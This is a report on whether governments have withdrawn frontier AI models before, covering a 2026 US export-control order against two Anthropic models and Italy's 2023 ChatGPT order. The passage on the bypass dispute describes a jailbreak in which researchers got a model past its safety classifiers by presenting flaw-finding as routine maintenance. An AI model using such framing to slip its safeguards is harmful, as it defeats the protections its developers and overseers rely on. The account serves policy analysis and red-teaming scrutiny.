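# Government orders to withdraw frontier AI models: is there a precedent?

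## What would count as a precedent

On 12 June 2026 the US Commerce Department told Anthropic, the San Francisco company that makes the Claude AI models, that it needed a licence before any foreign national could use its two newest models, Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5. According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), the order covered every foreign national inside or outside the United States, including the company's own employees. Anthropic switched both models off for everyone, including Americans. Commerce lifted the order on 30 June, and DW reported that Fable 5 would return worldwide the next day.

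Journalists and lawyers used the word "unprecedented" almost at once, but they applied it to different things. The Next Web's *US government orders Anthropic to kill Fable 5 and Mythos 5* (2026) called the whole event an "unprecedented AI model recall". Siddiqui's *The US government just forced Anthropic to pull its most advanced AI* (2026) also called it unprecedented, but then compared it with the 2019 export restrictions on the Chinese electronics company Huawei, so presumably only the target seemed new, not the legal tool. Bloomberg's *Anthropic Shuts Down Mythos Access After Sweeping US Order* (2026) applied the word to the order. Six days later, Bloomberg's *Lutnick’s Anthropic Crackdown Claims New Power Over AI Models* (2026) applied it to the use of export control law, the rules on which goods and technologies may go abroad.

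Other writers made narrower claims. The law firm Greenberg Traurig, in *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5*, called the order the first known US use of export controls to regulate a particular frontier model on national-security grounds. The law professor Alan Rozenshtein (2026), in *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI*, called it the first time a government had enforced export controls over access to an AI model. The word "enforced" matters because the Biden administration had put some AI models on the control list and the Trump administration then removed them. Nolan (2026), in *How a warning from Amazon led the White House to shut down*, added that the public was already using the model widely. Reuters, in *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence*, cited an export-control expert who said Commerce had never before used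 its power under a 2018 statute to control emerging technologies, a claim that has little to do with AI specifically.

The Associated Press was more careful than any of them. In a story published by ABC News as *Anthropic says it has taken its latest AI models offline to comply* (2026), it called the controls the government's "most significant step to date" to restrict top models, which allows for smaller steps before them.

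All of these claims can be true together, but most don't establish whether any government had withdrawn a frontier model before. Greenberg Traurig's claim could be refuted only by an earlier American case, under export law, on national-security grounds, about one named model. It would still be true even if a European privacy regulator had shut down the best model in the world in 2023. Each qualifier makes a claim of a "first" easier to defend but less informative about the event. Only the broad press claim is about the event itself, and the reporters who made it did not say what they were comparing it with.

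### Frontier models, weights and APIs

A frontier model is a general-purpose AI model at or near the highest capability available at the time. The term is relative, so a frontier model may be ordinary two years later. The US government has no public threshold that outsiders could apply instead. *Ceasefire, Not Peace Treaty* (2026), by the law firm Spencer Fane, explains that an executive order of 2 June 2026 left the designation of "covered frontier models" to a classified benchmarking process.

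Companies differ in what they hand over when they offer such a model. The model consists of its weights, billions of numbers set during training. Anyone who has the weights and enough computing power can run a private copy. Some developers publish their weights for download, while others keep them on their own servers and sell use of the model through an API (application programming interface). The customer's software sends a prompt over the internet, and the company's machines run the model and send back an answer. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* points out that a Fable 5 user never sees the weights, the architecture or the source code.

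A complete withdrawal is realistic only while one provider, or a handful, holds the model's weights. Whoever runs the servers can end API access worldwide in an evening, as Anthropic did. A developer that has published its weights can take down the download page, but copies on other people's machines will still work, and a government that wanted them gone would have to pursue each holder individually.

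An app is a further layer on top of a model. Fortune (2023) described ChatGPT, OpenAI's chatbot, as a conversational interface on top of a large language model. Many such products can use the same model. Greenberg Traurig warned clients that their sales platforms, coding tools and internal software might all be calling Fable 5 through the API without anyone logging in to an Anthropic product. A government that blocks one app may therefore leave every other route to the same model open.

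### Two meanings of "precedent"

In everyday use a precedent is an earlier event of the same kind, but in law it is an earlier decision that gives a later government or court support for doing the same. Spencer Fane used both senses when it wrote that the June episode set a "concrete and unprecedented precedent for software". Four members of the House of Representatives used the second sense in a letter to Commerce on 18 June (Office of Rep. Liccardo, 2026). They warned that the action "may establish a precedent" for other developers, and asked whether Commerce had sent similar letters to anyone else or meant to.

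Some precedents give an order stronger legal support than others. When an appeals court upholds an order, its ruling binds the courts below it. A single trial judge's ruling binds nobody outside the case, though other judges may find it persuasive. An agency's own past practice is weaker still. Officials can point out that they issued such an order once and that no court stopped them, but they have never had to defend it in court.

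An event can be the first of its kind without settling any law. On 23 June a legal-technology company, Legion LegalTech, sued the federal government in Washington. It asked a judge to vacate the order, as The Next Web reported in *Legion LegalTech sues US over Anthropic Fable 5 and Mythos 5 shutdown* (2026). Legion dropped the case after the order ended and access came back, according to *Diana Lyn Curtis Shutzer Comments on AI Export Controls in Law360*, a notice from Spencer Fane, the firm that represented Legion. The suit produced no ruling on whether Commerce had the power it used, and Commerce reserved the right to reimpose the licence requirement.

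A dispute can also produce a judicial decision that offers only indirect legal authority on whether officials may switch off a model. Earlier in 2026 the Pentagon labelled Anthropic a supply chain risk after a quarrel over military uses of its models. In August US District Judge Rita Lin held that the Pentagon had acted illegally (Huamani, 2026, *Judge says Pentagon's measures against Anthropic were 'illegal and baseless'*). Her decision concerns the punishment of a company for criticising the government rather than the withdrawal of a model.

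### Five conditions

Whether the June order had a forerunner is a question about events, so it needs a test for events. The one below is a working test and comes from no statute or court. An earlier event counts as a precedent if it meets all five conditions:

1. The act was official and binding: a public authority issued it, and disobedience carried a legal penalty.
2. It was aimed at a model, and not only at an app, a company or a use of data.
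3. The model was at the frontier at the time.
4. People already had access to the model.
5. Access ended because of the act.

An order counts as binding here if it threatens legal penalties, whether or not it is lawful. The Commerce letter did so, threatening "prompt criminal and civil penalties", as Reuters reported. A company facing prosecution has to decide within hours whether to comply, while a court may need months to rule on whether the threat was legally sound. If the test required an order to be beyond legal challenge, the June order might fail it too.

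A request with no penalty attached does not count as a precedent, even when the company complies, because the company can refuse. According to White House adviser David Sacks, as relayed by Nolan, the administration first asked Anthropic to fix the problem or withdraw the model, and Anthropic's chief executive declined. Fable 5 stayed online until the letter came. There is a strong objection that no request is quite voluntary when the government has just threatened the company with criminal penalties. Spencer Fane argued roughly this about the voluntary vetting scheme in the 2 June executive order.

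The condition about the target is the hardest to apply. Two cases are easy: the June letter put a licence requirement on Fable 5 and Mythos 5 by name, while the Pentagon's label was aimed at Anthropic as a supplier. Orders about data are harder to classify. A regulator may object only to how a company handles personal information, but the company may be unable to comply quickly without switching the service off. Users then lose the model even though no official judged it too dangerous to offer. The condition includes the word "only" because of such cases, and reasonable people will draw the line in slightly different places.

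Frontier status depends on a model's overall capability, regardless of the government's specific complaint. According to Nolan, an administration official told the news site Axios that no other model on the market exceeded the level Mythos had reached. Anthropic replied that other public models could find the same software flaws cited in the government's complaint. Both statements can be true, but the official's is enough to establish frontier status. The condition matters because people who lose an outdated model can switch to a better one.

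An order counts as a withdrawal only if people already had access to the model. Otherwise, the government is delaying or forbidding a launch. Anthropic itself used the word "recalling", which implies that the model already had customers. Those customers may have built a business on it, as Legion had; Legion told the court that the harm was "immediate, irreparable, and existential". A model that was never released has no customers to harm in this way. There is no minimum number of users, so Fable 5, which had gone to the general public, and Mythos 5, which had gone to a much smaller group, both count.

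Whether an order caused a withdrawal can be hard to judge, even in the June case. The order directly ended foreign nationals' access, which would be a withdrawal by itself. But CADE, in *Anthropic disables Fable 5 and Mythos 5 after US order*, stressed that the directive did not order a general shutdown, so a strict reader could conclude that Americans lost the models through Anthropic's choice of how to comply. Their loss still followed from the order because, as Rozenshtein noted, the company could not reliably sort its users by nationality. The test therefore covers what an order brings about, even where its wording requires less. It excludes cases where a company had its own reasons to pull a model and would have done so anyway.

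### How far an order reaches

Territory is a separate scale that runs from one country to the whole world. The 2023 Italian case is near the bottom. Fortune reported that OpenAI disabled ChatGPT for users in Italy after an order from the country's data-protection regulator. An order covering a bloc such as the European Union would be somewhere in the middle, and the June 2026 case is at the top.

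This report rates an order's reach on a separate scale, because making worldwide effect a sixth condition would bias the result. Global reach generally requires legal power over the company that holds the servers, and only a few governments have that power over a frontier developer. A sixth condition would exclude every other government's orders unexamined. With a separate scale, a one-country order can be a full precedent for the act of withdrawal even if it is a poor one for the extent.

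A case's place on the scale depends on where people lost access. The Commerce letter covered exports to every destination and foreign nationals everywhere, but the outage also affected US citizens at home. Its geographic reach also explains much of the reaction abroad. Nolan reported the view of Édouard Philippe, a former French prime minister, that others can unplug the infrastructure they control. People in France lost a model in 2026 because of a decision in Washington, whereas the regulator that cut off people in Italy in 2023 was Italian.

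### An invented case

Suppose a country's interior ministry writes to an AI company based there. The company's newest model is the strongest on the market, and the public has been using it for two months. Officials fear that it could help someone design a pathogen. In the letter, they name the model and ask the company to switch it off by Friday, but they cite no law and mention no penalty. The company switches the model off worldwide on Thursday and tells its customers that the letter is the reason.

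This case meets four of the conditions but not the one requiring binding force. It was an official request, and although it applied worldwide, the company could have refused it. The ministry did not have to identify a legal power to make the request, so a later ministry that wants to compel a company cannot use this case to show that it has one.

If the letter also threatened a fine under a named statute, the case would count as a precedent, but any one of four further changes would disqualify it again. If the ministry had forbidden only the company's use of citizens' medical records, and the company had shut the model down while it sorted the records out, the target would have been data. If rivals had overtaken the model three years earlier, the order would have removed something that few people still needed. If the letter had arrived two weeks before the launch, nobody would have lost anything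 they were using. And if the company had announced in the spring that it would retire the model that same Thursday, the letter would have changed nothing.

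## The US order against Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 on 9 June 2026. They are the same underlying model. According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), Fable 5 was released to the general public with heavy restrictions on cybersecurity work. Mythos 5 had fewer restrictions, so Anthropic gave it only to a small number of trusted organisations in Project Glasswing, its defensive cybersecurity programme.

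The argument that broke out three days later was about Fable 5's restrictions. Anthropic trains the model to decline dangerous requests. It also runs classifiers, smaller AI systems that monitor each exchange and block the model when a request or an answer looks harmful. Because classifiers make mistakes, Anthropic set them to block many requests that were probably harmless, and it made this "safety margin" much wider for Fable 5 than for any earlier model. The margin frustrated users with legitimate security work to do. It also meant that someone who got past the classifiers had not necessarily reached anything dangerous, because the classifiers blocked harmless work too.

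In the weeks before the launch, Anthropic worked with the US government, the UK's AI Security Institute and private testers, who spent thousands of hours in total trying to break the safeguards. It is less clear whether the government approved the release. Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026) cites a source close to the company who said Anthropic had given notice several times and nobody had objected. Two days later, Axios' *They screwed us* (2026) reported the company's stronger claim that it had explicit approval. In the same story, an administration official said Anthropic had known someone might get around the safeguards and released the model anyway.

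The White House told Axios that it had first threatened Anthropic with export controls a couple of weeks earlier, after learning that a foreign entity with ties to the Chinese Communist Party had access to Mythos. A source close to Anthropic said that the case involved a global telecom company and that Anthropic had cut off the access without any such threat.

### The calls of 11 and 12 June

On the night of Thursday 11 June, Amazon told administration officials that its researchers had got past Fable 5's safeguards. Amazon is a major investor in Anthropic and supplies much of its cloud computing. At least five other companies also called officials that evening or the next morning, according to Axios.

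It is unclear who started the process that led to the order. Nolan cited a report that the government had asked Amazon for feedback on the new model, but Amazon said only that governments often seek its advice. Accounts also conflict on what Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, did. Axios reported that he called Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent on Thursday about these two models. Thezvi's *The Once And Future Fable #3* quotes the Financial Times as reporting that he spoke to officials on Friday about the capabilities of frontier models in general.

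Both sides agree that officials asked Anthropic on Friday to take the model down, but they agree on little else about the day. An official told Axios that the administration began early and spent hours on the request. An Anthropic source said that the company got a call at 1 pm Eastern time giving it 90 minutes to remove both models because of a "national security threat", with no further details. NDTV's *Inside 24-Hour Talks That Led White House To Act Against Anthropic's AI* reported that officials tried to persuade the company for around 24 hours, which is very unlikely if Amazon called on Thursday night and the order went out on Friday afternoon.

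The 90 minutes ran out at about 2:30 pm with Fable 5 still online. *The whirlwind 24 hours that led to export controls on Anthropic* (Cai and Haslett, 2026) describes a series of tense calls that day between officials and Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive. Amodei argued that the bypass was narrow. Bessent replied during one call that Amodei was making a bad decision, according to Politico reporting relayed by Nolan. PBS reported that President Trump sided with those who were worried.

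Anthropic received the Commerce Department's letter at 5:21 pm, signed by Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick. *Washington Pulled the Plug on Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5 models* (Paganini, 2026) reported that Lutnick had drafted it with officials from the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), which runs the department's export controls. Anthropic switched the models off that night, less than four days after Fable 5 became available to the public. Willison (2026), a software developer, had set a script to greet Fable 5 about once a minute. It got a reply at 9:58 pm and an error message at 9:59.

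### What the letter required

The document was an "is-informed letter", as Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) explains. BIS uses such letters to impose a licence requirement immediately on one named company, without the public rulemaking that a general control normally involves.

Bloomberg obtained a copy of the letter, and News Times published its story as *Lutnick's letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models*. Until further notice, Anthropic had to apply for an individual licence before it exported, re-exported or transferred either model "to any destination worldwide or to any 'foreign person' wherever located". The wording also covered "deemed" exports, in which giving controlled technology to a foreigner inside the United States counts as sending it to that person's home country, so the rule applied to Anthropic's own foreign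 staff.

That wording allowed Americans in the United States to keep using both models. Lutnick did not forbid foreign access outright either, since Anthropic could in principle have applied for licences and Commerce could have granted them. But the company would have needed licences for users in most of the world, and it had to stop serving them while it applied.

Lutnick gave little explanation. Reuters, which also saw the letter, reported that he cited a risk that military-intelligence users in China, Russia or other countries of concern might use the models. Bloomberg, which saw the same letter, wrote that he gave no basis for the restrictions. The two accounts are compatible because Lutnick named a kind of risk but, according to Anthropic, gave no specific details of the concern. Anthropic did not go to court that evening over the separate question of whether Commerce could lawfully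 treat use of a model over the internet as an export.

### Why Americans lost access too

Anthropic already blocked access from China, but sorting users by nationality is harder than sorting them by location. The order counted a French engineer working in Chicago as a foreign person, along with even a single Canadian employee of an American firm that had built Fable 5 into its software. Fortune (2026) attributed the total shutdown to this deemed-export standard and the lack of any nationality check. The order took effect immediately, and misjudging a user's nationality could have exposed Anthropic to prosecution.

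This explains Friday night better than the following two weeks. Given time, Anthropic could presumably have checked the citizenship of staff at some American business customers and restored those customers' access. The letter allowed this, though the process would have been slow and incomplete.

But the government seems to have wanted the models taken down for everyone. The Wall Street Journal reporters Robert McMillan and Amrith Ramkumar, quoted by thezvi, described a call between Amodei and Lutnick that evening. "This means we can't have the model out," Amodei said. "That's the point," Lutnick answered. A copied post on Backlist's *New nugget in our latest story on the Anthropic Fable saga* gives the same exchange. The account deserves some caution because the Journal attributed it to unnamed people familiar with the call, but it fits the day's other events. According to the Anthropic source,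 the 1 pm caller had already demanded that the company take both models down, without mentioning sorting users by nationality.

"Withdrawal by order" is therefore a fair description. Officials asked for a takedown, did not get one, and then imposed a rule that the company could obey at short notice only by taking the models down. The man who signed the rule apparently knew this. Just Security's *The Mythos Recall and Washington’s Missing AI Safety Playbook* uses the blunter word "recall".

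### The dispute over the bypass

Amazon's researchers had got Fable 5 to identify software flaws by presenting the task as ordinary maintenance. The model's safeguards should have blocked this work. Anthropic's critics and defenders mostly accept this account but disagree about whether it mattered.

David Sacks publicly made the government's case the next day, writing that a partner trusted by both sides had found the bypass and that the administration had issued the order "reluctantly". According to Tom's Hardware's *US government warned Anthropic that Fable 5 had been jailbroken* (2026), he also argued that Anthropic had itself lobbied for the government to regulate Mythos as a cyberweapon, and that a bypass letting people operate a cyberweapon was hard to dismiss as minor. He said Anthropic had prioritised keeping its consumer product online even though it markets itself on safety. He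 denied that the order was linked to Anthropic's earlier quarrel with the Pentagon.

Other officials complained about the company's attitude as much as its software. Bracy's *The global implications of the White House's export controls on Anthropic* quotes a Politico report in which one of them described export controls as "a last resort after begging them for hours to work with us". A source familiar with the government's thinking told Axios that the order would never have happened if Anthropic had moved to fix the problem or pause access. Fox Business' *Trump admin says Anthropic's 'recklessness' triggered export controls on latest AI models* (2026) reported a claim that officials could not reach Amodei because he was at a wellness retreat. A source close to Anthropic denied that there was a retreat and said executives were in touch with the White House within 15 minutes.

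Anthropic did not remove Fable 5 when officials asked; the model was still running that evening. The two sides give conflicting accounts of whether the company also refused to fix it. The same source told Fox Business that Anthropic had never refused to fix anything and that officials had given it no details in the first call. If so, the company could have done little about the flaw in 90 minutes.

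In its statement on the night of the order, Anthropic said that the government had given it only verbal evidence, but that it had reviewed a report it believed was the basis for the order. The company had therefore seen a written account of the finding by then, though apparently not from the government, and was responding to the substance of that finding. Kahn (2026), Fortune's AI editor, noted in *‘Fix this code’* that it was unclear when Amazon had first contacted Anthropic about the issue.

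Anthropic called the flaws in the demonstration minor and already known. In its 30 June post, it supported its claim about other public models by reporting that Claude Opus 4.8, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7 had all found the same flaws in tests. Anthropic also disclosed in the post that Fable 5 had in one case produced code showing how to exploit a flaw, which its first statement had not mentioned. It said that every model it tested could do the same, including the small and older Claude Haiku 4.5.

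The company was testing its own product, but the results bear directly on an official's claim to Fox Business that the workaround opened the full cyber abilities of the more advanced model. If a model as weak as Haiku 4.5 could reproduce the report's most alarming result, the report did not demonstrate those abilities. According to Kahn, Mythos stood out because it could find several flaws and chain them into a whole attack by itself, and the bypass unlocked nothing like that.

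A better argument for the officials, which thezvi set out and then rejected, is that even if the researchers got only harmless help, they still got past the safeguards, and the next person to do so might ask for something worse. On this view the comparison with weaker models misses the point, because getting past their safeguards gives access to nothing as dangerous. Anthropic's answer is that a trick that works inside the safety margin may still fail on clearly malicious requests, and that no tester had found a "universal" jailbreak, one that unlocks a whole range of harmful behaviour. To settle the matter, thezvi suggested an experiment: take unpatched software in which Mythos had found an exploitable flaw that weaker models could not exploit, have someone attack it through Fable 5 with Amazon's technique, and compare the result with attempts through weaker models. That would have been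 a much better test than the one in the report, which used flaws that the researchers already knew about.

Suspected Chinese access is an even weaker reason for the order. Albergotti (2026), in *White House’s export limits on Anthropic linked to concerns about Chinese access*, cited a person familiar with the matter who said officials acted partly because they suspected a China-linked group had gained access to Mythos. Anthropic replied that the White House had not raised Chinese access in its conversations about the bypass. thezvi, citing The Verge, attributed the report to confusion with the brief incident some weeks earlier.

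#### Moussouris and the open letter

Only one outside expert is known to have read Amazon's report at the time. Katie Moussouris, who runs the security company Luta Security and has advised the US government on cybersecurity, reviewed it at Anthropic's request. She wrote that the researchers had used code with publicly known flaws and code with flaws they had planted, and had needed several manual steps to turn the model's output into test scripts. In her view, Fable 5 had repaired code, explained why the repair mattered and checked that it worked, which is what defenders need an AI model to do. She told Axios that the government's response was "way out of line with what's actually in the research report".

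Because Anthropic chose her, her description of the report calls for some care, though nobody has shown that it was wrong. The administration objected to her politics, and an official called her a "radical Democrat". Kahn relayed a suggestion that hiring her might have helped prompt the order. But by Axios' account, the company enlisted her after the models had gone offline, so her involvement would have soured the talks but could not have caused the order.

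Moussouris also wrote that the weakness "cannot meaningfully be fixed" and that any attempt would make the model worse for defenders. Anthropic then trained a new classifier that, by the company's own figures, blocks the technique in more than 99% of cases. But the company conceded that the classifier also flags harmless requests more often during ordinary coding and debugging, the drawback she had warned about.

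On 14 June, security professionals published an open letter asking Lutnick and the National Cyber Director, Sean Cairncross, for the government to lift the restrictions and commit to an open, scientific process for judging AI risks. Alex Stamos, a former chief security officer of Facebook, organised the letter. Early reports counted about 80 signatures, and PYMNTS's *Cybersecurity Experts Ask Feds to Lift Restrictions on Mythos* later counted more than 120, from people at companies including Nvidia, Adobe and Google.

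The signers mainly argued that withdrawing the American models would hurt defenders more than attackers. They wrote that Anthropic's models were good at finding flaws but "not uniquely good", that security teams already used several others for the same work, and that Chinese models with downloadable weights were only months behind. They also noted that Fable 5's protections were so strict that people in the field had joked about them on launch day.

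The signers understood security work, but most had not read the report. Their letter is good evidence about what security teams do with AI and how common the ability to find bugs is among models. It is weaker evidence about what Amazon had found, since outsiders had to rely on Moussouris for that. The letter also slightly weakens its own case, because if other models did the work equally well, defenders lost less when Fable 5 and Mythos 5 were withdrawn. The signers could answer that small advantages add up across thousands of systems, or that Mythos 5 was better at tasks other than the one in the report.

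### How the models came back

Senior technical staff from Anthropic travelled to Washington that weekend and met Commerce officials on Monday 15 June. The talks continued until the end of the month, "outside of public view" in the words of a later U.S. Senate (2026) letter.

Officials gave different answers about what would end the restrictions. One told Axios that the model had to stay locked down, perhaps for a few weeks, until the government had hardened its own national-security systems (*Trump admin blocks foreign access to Anthropic's most powerful AI*, 2026). Another told the Financial Times that a patch for the bypass could resolve the stand-off (The Irish Times, *Anthropic scrambles after Trump administration freezes its top AI models*, 2026). A source familiar with the administration's thinking told Axios that if perfect protection was impossible, a change of attitude might be enough.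 Anthropic could write a patch but could not control how quickly the government secured its own systems. The four members of the U.S. House of Representatives who wrote to Lutnick on 18 June also asked him what criteria he would use and who would decide.

In the meantime, the British prime minister, Keir Starmer, asked for an exemption for British people and companies, but the US government refused, according to posts that thezvi collected. An administration official called exempting any country "completely illogical".

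The government first eased the order on 26 June, and only for Mythos 5. Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* quoted Lutnick's second letter. Anthropic no longer needed a licence to provide Mythos 5 to the organisations listed in an annex, to their foreign employees, or to its own foreign staff. Lutnick wrote that he had found appropriate safeguards in place. He kept the power to change the list "at any time" and to adjust the licence requirement if circumstances changed. Fable 5 remained unavailable. The same day, OpenAI limited the launch of its GPT-5.6 models at the government's request.

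Mythos 5, the version with fewer safeguards, became available again before Fable 5. That is odd if the problem was a flaw in Fable 5's safeguards, but less so if officials cared mainly about who was using the model. A short list of organisations that run and defend critical infrastructure is easier to trust than the general public.

American staff at the organisations listed in the letter of 26 June had never needed a licence under the original order. Yet Anthropic described the letter as government approval to deploy Mythos 5 to a set of US organisations, and restored their access only after it arrived. In practice, the company treated a rule about foreigners as a ban that also had to be lifted for Americans.

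Lutnick ended the licence requirement for both models on 30 June. He wrote to Tom Brown, Anthropic's chief compute officer, that a licence was "no longer required" (Baran, 2026, *U.S. Lifts Export Controls on Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5*). He based the decision on Anthropic's commitments to look for and address security risks proactively, to work with the government on protocols for Mythos, Fable and future models, and to report malicious activity (Sobhan, 2026, *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models*). Lutnick reserved the right to bring the restrictions back if Anthropic failed to keep these commitments or if circumstances changed.

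Anthropic's post of the same day is more specific about what it would do:

- For models that push the frontier forward in areas relevant to national security, it will give designated government partners early access to the model and its safeguards, so that they can test both before a broad release.
- When it learns of a significant jailbreak or pattern of misuse, it will investigate quickly, tell the relevant officials and share the new safeguards it builds in response.
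- It will set up dedicated teams for joint research with the government and give that work a significant amount of computing power.
- It will help to develop a voluntary security standard for all frontier developers.

The company described these as a mixture of existing work and new proposals, so not all of them resulted from the order. Anthropic had already been sharing models with government testers for nearly two years. But the letter concerned only two existing models, and a promise about future ones is a significant concession. Lutnick's reserved power gives the company a strong reason to keep that promise, because the department might use that power against Fable 5 if Anthropic launched its next model over an official's objection.

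Anthropic also reported that researchers at the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, a testing body inside Commerce, had examined the old and new safeguards and agreed that both were extraordinarily strong. If so, the department's own specialists thought well of safeguards that the department had treated as a national-security problem. In a post quoted by Enterprise AI World's *Anthropic Enables the Redeployment of Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5*, Lutnick instead said that Commerce had worked with the company "to analyze and approve Fable 5", although no statute required the department to approve the model before Anthropic released it.

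Fable 5 returned to users worldwide on 1 July, first on Anthropic's own services, with Amazon's, Google's and Microsoft's cloud platforms to follow. Bove (2026) called the settlement a "fragile truce" in *Anthropic’s AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff*. By 30 June, Anthropic no longer needed a licence to offer Mythos 5 to other Glasswing partners at home and abroad, but it said that day that it was still coordinating with government officials on widening access to them.

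### Applying the five conditions

The order meets all five conditions for a precedent, though some fit more closely than others. This is to be expected, since the conditions describe this kind of event.

The order's binding force is its clearest feature. The request on the afternoon of 12 June changed nothing, but Fable 5 was gone four hours and 38 minutes after the letter arrived. The company, the models and the alleged flaw were the same throughout, and real events seldom allow such a clear comparison between a request and an order. The sequence is also evidence that the order caused the withdrawal, because Anthropic had shown that afternoon that it would not have removed the models by choice.

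Some critics suspected that Anthropic was the real target, even though Lutnick named only two of its models. Dean Ball, who served briefly in the Trump administration, said he could not tell whether the order was "lawfare against Anthropic in particular or extreme national-security hawkery", as Nolan reported. A grudge might explain why officials acted so quickly, but they acted only against the two models, and anyone could still use Claude Opus 4.8 the next morning.

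Fable 5's frontier status is slightly harder to establish than Mythos 5's. Anthropic says that Mythos 5 finds and exploits software flaws better than any other model, but that Fable 5, with its safeguards, offers attackers nothing unique. The claim about Fable 5 covers only hacking, however. Fable 5 ran on the same underlying model as Mythos 5, and Anthropic had built the safeguards so that it could offer the model's other abilities to everyone.

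People were already using both models. Anthropic described a product "deployed to hundreds of millions of people", which presumably counts everyone who had access to Fable 5, not just those who used it in the four days. The Glasswing partners were few, but they were using Mythos 5 on real systems.

Users then lost access for less than three weeks, so in everyday language the event was a suspension. But a user who needed Fable 5 on 13 June could not know that access would return so soon, because Lutnick had written "until further notice".

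## Italy's order against ChatGPT in 2023

Three years before the Commerce letter, people in Italy lost access to a frontier model because of a regulator's order. On 30 March 2023, Italy's data protection authority, the Garante per la protezione dei dati personali, ordered OpenAI to limit its processing of the personal data of people in Italy. OpenAI responded by blocking ChatGPT there for about four weeks.

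*The Unintended Consequences of Censoring Digital Technology* (Kreitmeir and Raschky, 2023) states that China, Russia and North Korea had banned ChatGPT before Italy did. These reported bans are the strongest candidate for an earlier precedent, but the paper names no order. OpenAI also did not offer ChatGPT in those countries, so a ban would not have withdrawn official access from anyone.

### The order of 30 March

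The authority acted under the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's privacy law. Article 58 lets a national regulator temporarily or permanently limit or ban a company's processing of personal data. "Processing" covers almost anything a company can do with information about an identifiable person, including storing it and training a model on it.

In the order, which Diffchecker's *Provvedimento del 30 marzo 2023* gives in two machine translations, the authority made four complaints about OpenAI. The company had not told users or non-users what it was doing with their data. It had no adequate legal basis for collecting personal data to train the algorithms behind ChatGPT. ChatGPT sometimes got facts about people wrong, which the authority treated as inaccurate processing of their data. OpenAI did not check users' ages, so young children could get unsuitable answers, even though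 its terms limited the service to people aged 13 and over.

News reports, such as AGI's *"Raccolta illecita di dati", dal Garante stop a ChatGPT* (2023), also mentioned a data breach. On 20 March, a bug had shown some users the titles of other people's chats, and it might also have exposed subscribers' names, email addresses and partial card details. The breach started the inquiry, according to the Garante's final decision in the case, *Provvedimento del 2 novembre 2024* (2024). The Garante's press release, reproduced in CR-online's *Stop to ChatGPT by the Italian SA*, mentioned it too, but the order itself does not list it among its grounds. The Garante later estimated that the breach might have affected 440 people in Italy.

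OpenAI had to limit its processing of the personal data of everyone in Italy from the time it received the order for as long as the inquiry continued. The authority warned OpenAI that if it disobeyed, it would face a criminal penalty under Italy's privacy code and fines under the GDPR. It gave OpenAI 20 days to report what it had done.

The authority's president, Pasquale Stanzione, signed the order alone, using a rule for cases too urgent to wait for the four-member board. The board ratified it on 8 April. Carlo Blengino, an Italian lawyer whose comments Benedetto (2023) quoted on a mailing list, objected that the order did not explain the urgency. He had a point, since ChatGPT had been public for four months and most of the complaints against it had been true since its launch.

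### How a limit on data switched off a model

Stanzione never told OpenAI to close ChatGPT, and the order does not name GPT-4 or any other model. But a chatbot cannot answer people without processing their data. OpenAI held each user's account details, and many of the prompts contained personal information. OpenAI could obey immediately only by refusing to serve Italy. Liguori and Foco (2023) reported in *The Italian Data Protection Authority orders the temporary limitation of the processing* that it did so.

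The order applied to people located in Italy, whatever their nationality. OpenAI could limit the outage to Italy because an internet company can estimate a user's location from the connection. Lutnick's 2026 letter used nationality instead. The order and the letter differed in reach partly because of how officials defined the protected or excluded group, and partly because of how much power each government had.

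Blocking users in Italy only roughly matched what the order required. The block stopped Italians from using ChatGPT even for tasks such as editing a spreadsheet, while people in France could presumably still ask it about a named Italian whose details were in the training data. Read literally, the order covered that person's data too. The authority does not seem to have objected, and it began negotiating with OpenAI within days.

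OpenAI had released GPT-4, then the strongest publicly available model, in mid-March. According to the Garante, the free version of ChatGPT ran on the older GPT-3.5 and the paid version on GPT-4. ChatGPT had 1.8 million monthly active users in Italy that March, but only paid subscribers lost access to a frontier model. The order covered only data that OpenAI processed through ChatGPT, so it did not apply to other companies' products built on the same models.

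### The April conditions and the return

OpenAI wrote to the authority on 3 April offering to meet, and its executives spoke to the authority's board by video on 5 April. The company then asked the authority to lift the order. On 11 April the board agreed to suspend it on nine conditions, set out in the Garante's *Provvedimento dell'11 aprile 2023* (2023). OpenAI had to meet seven of them by 30 April before ChatGPT could return, according to the Garante's press release *ChatGPT* (2023).

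| What the authority required | Deadline | What OpenAI did |
|---|---|---|
| Publish a notice explaining how it trains on personal data | 30 April | Published a new privacy policy and help pages |
| Let people object to training on data obtained from third parties | 30 April | Put up a form for people in Europe |
| Let people correct false information about them, or erase their data if correction was impossible | 30 April | Took requests by form or email, and said it was still studying correction |
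| Show the notice before people register | 30 April | Added links to the home, log-in and registration pages |
| Stop citing its contract with users as the legal basis for training on their data | 30 April | Cited its "legitimate interest" instead |
| Let users object to training on their own chats | 30 April | Added an opt-out form |
| Ask users their age | 30 April | Turned away new users who gave an age under 13, and asked teenagers to confirm a parent's consent |
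| Submit a plan for verifying ages | 31 May, for use by 30 September | Suggested several methods, then chose an outside firm, Yoti |
| Run an information campaign agreed with the authority | 15 May | Placed newspaper notices and gave an interview without agreeing them first |

OpenAI reported on 28 April that it had met the first seven requirements, and ChatGPT returned to Italy the same day. IAPP's *Garante permits reactivation of ChatGPT in Italy* described the main changes as a more visible privacy policy and new ways to opt out.

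The authority had objected in March that ChatGPT produced false information about people, but it accepted less than it had asked for on accuracy. OpenAI still had no dependable way to correct the false information. None of the seven conditions required OpenAI to retrain GPT-4, add a safeguard against dangerous requests or test what the model could do. The company restored its service by changing notices, forms and the legal justification for its training.

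### The fine and its annulment

The dispute continued after users had returned. OpenAI's newspaper campaign annoyed the authority, which had wanted to approve the content and had also asked for a campaign on radio and television. In January 2024 the authority opened formal proceedings. On 2 November it fined OpenAI €15 million, about 1.58% of its worldwide turnover for 2023, and ordered the company to run a six-month information campaign.

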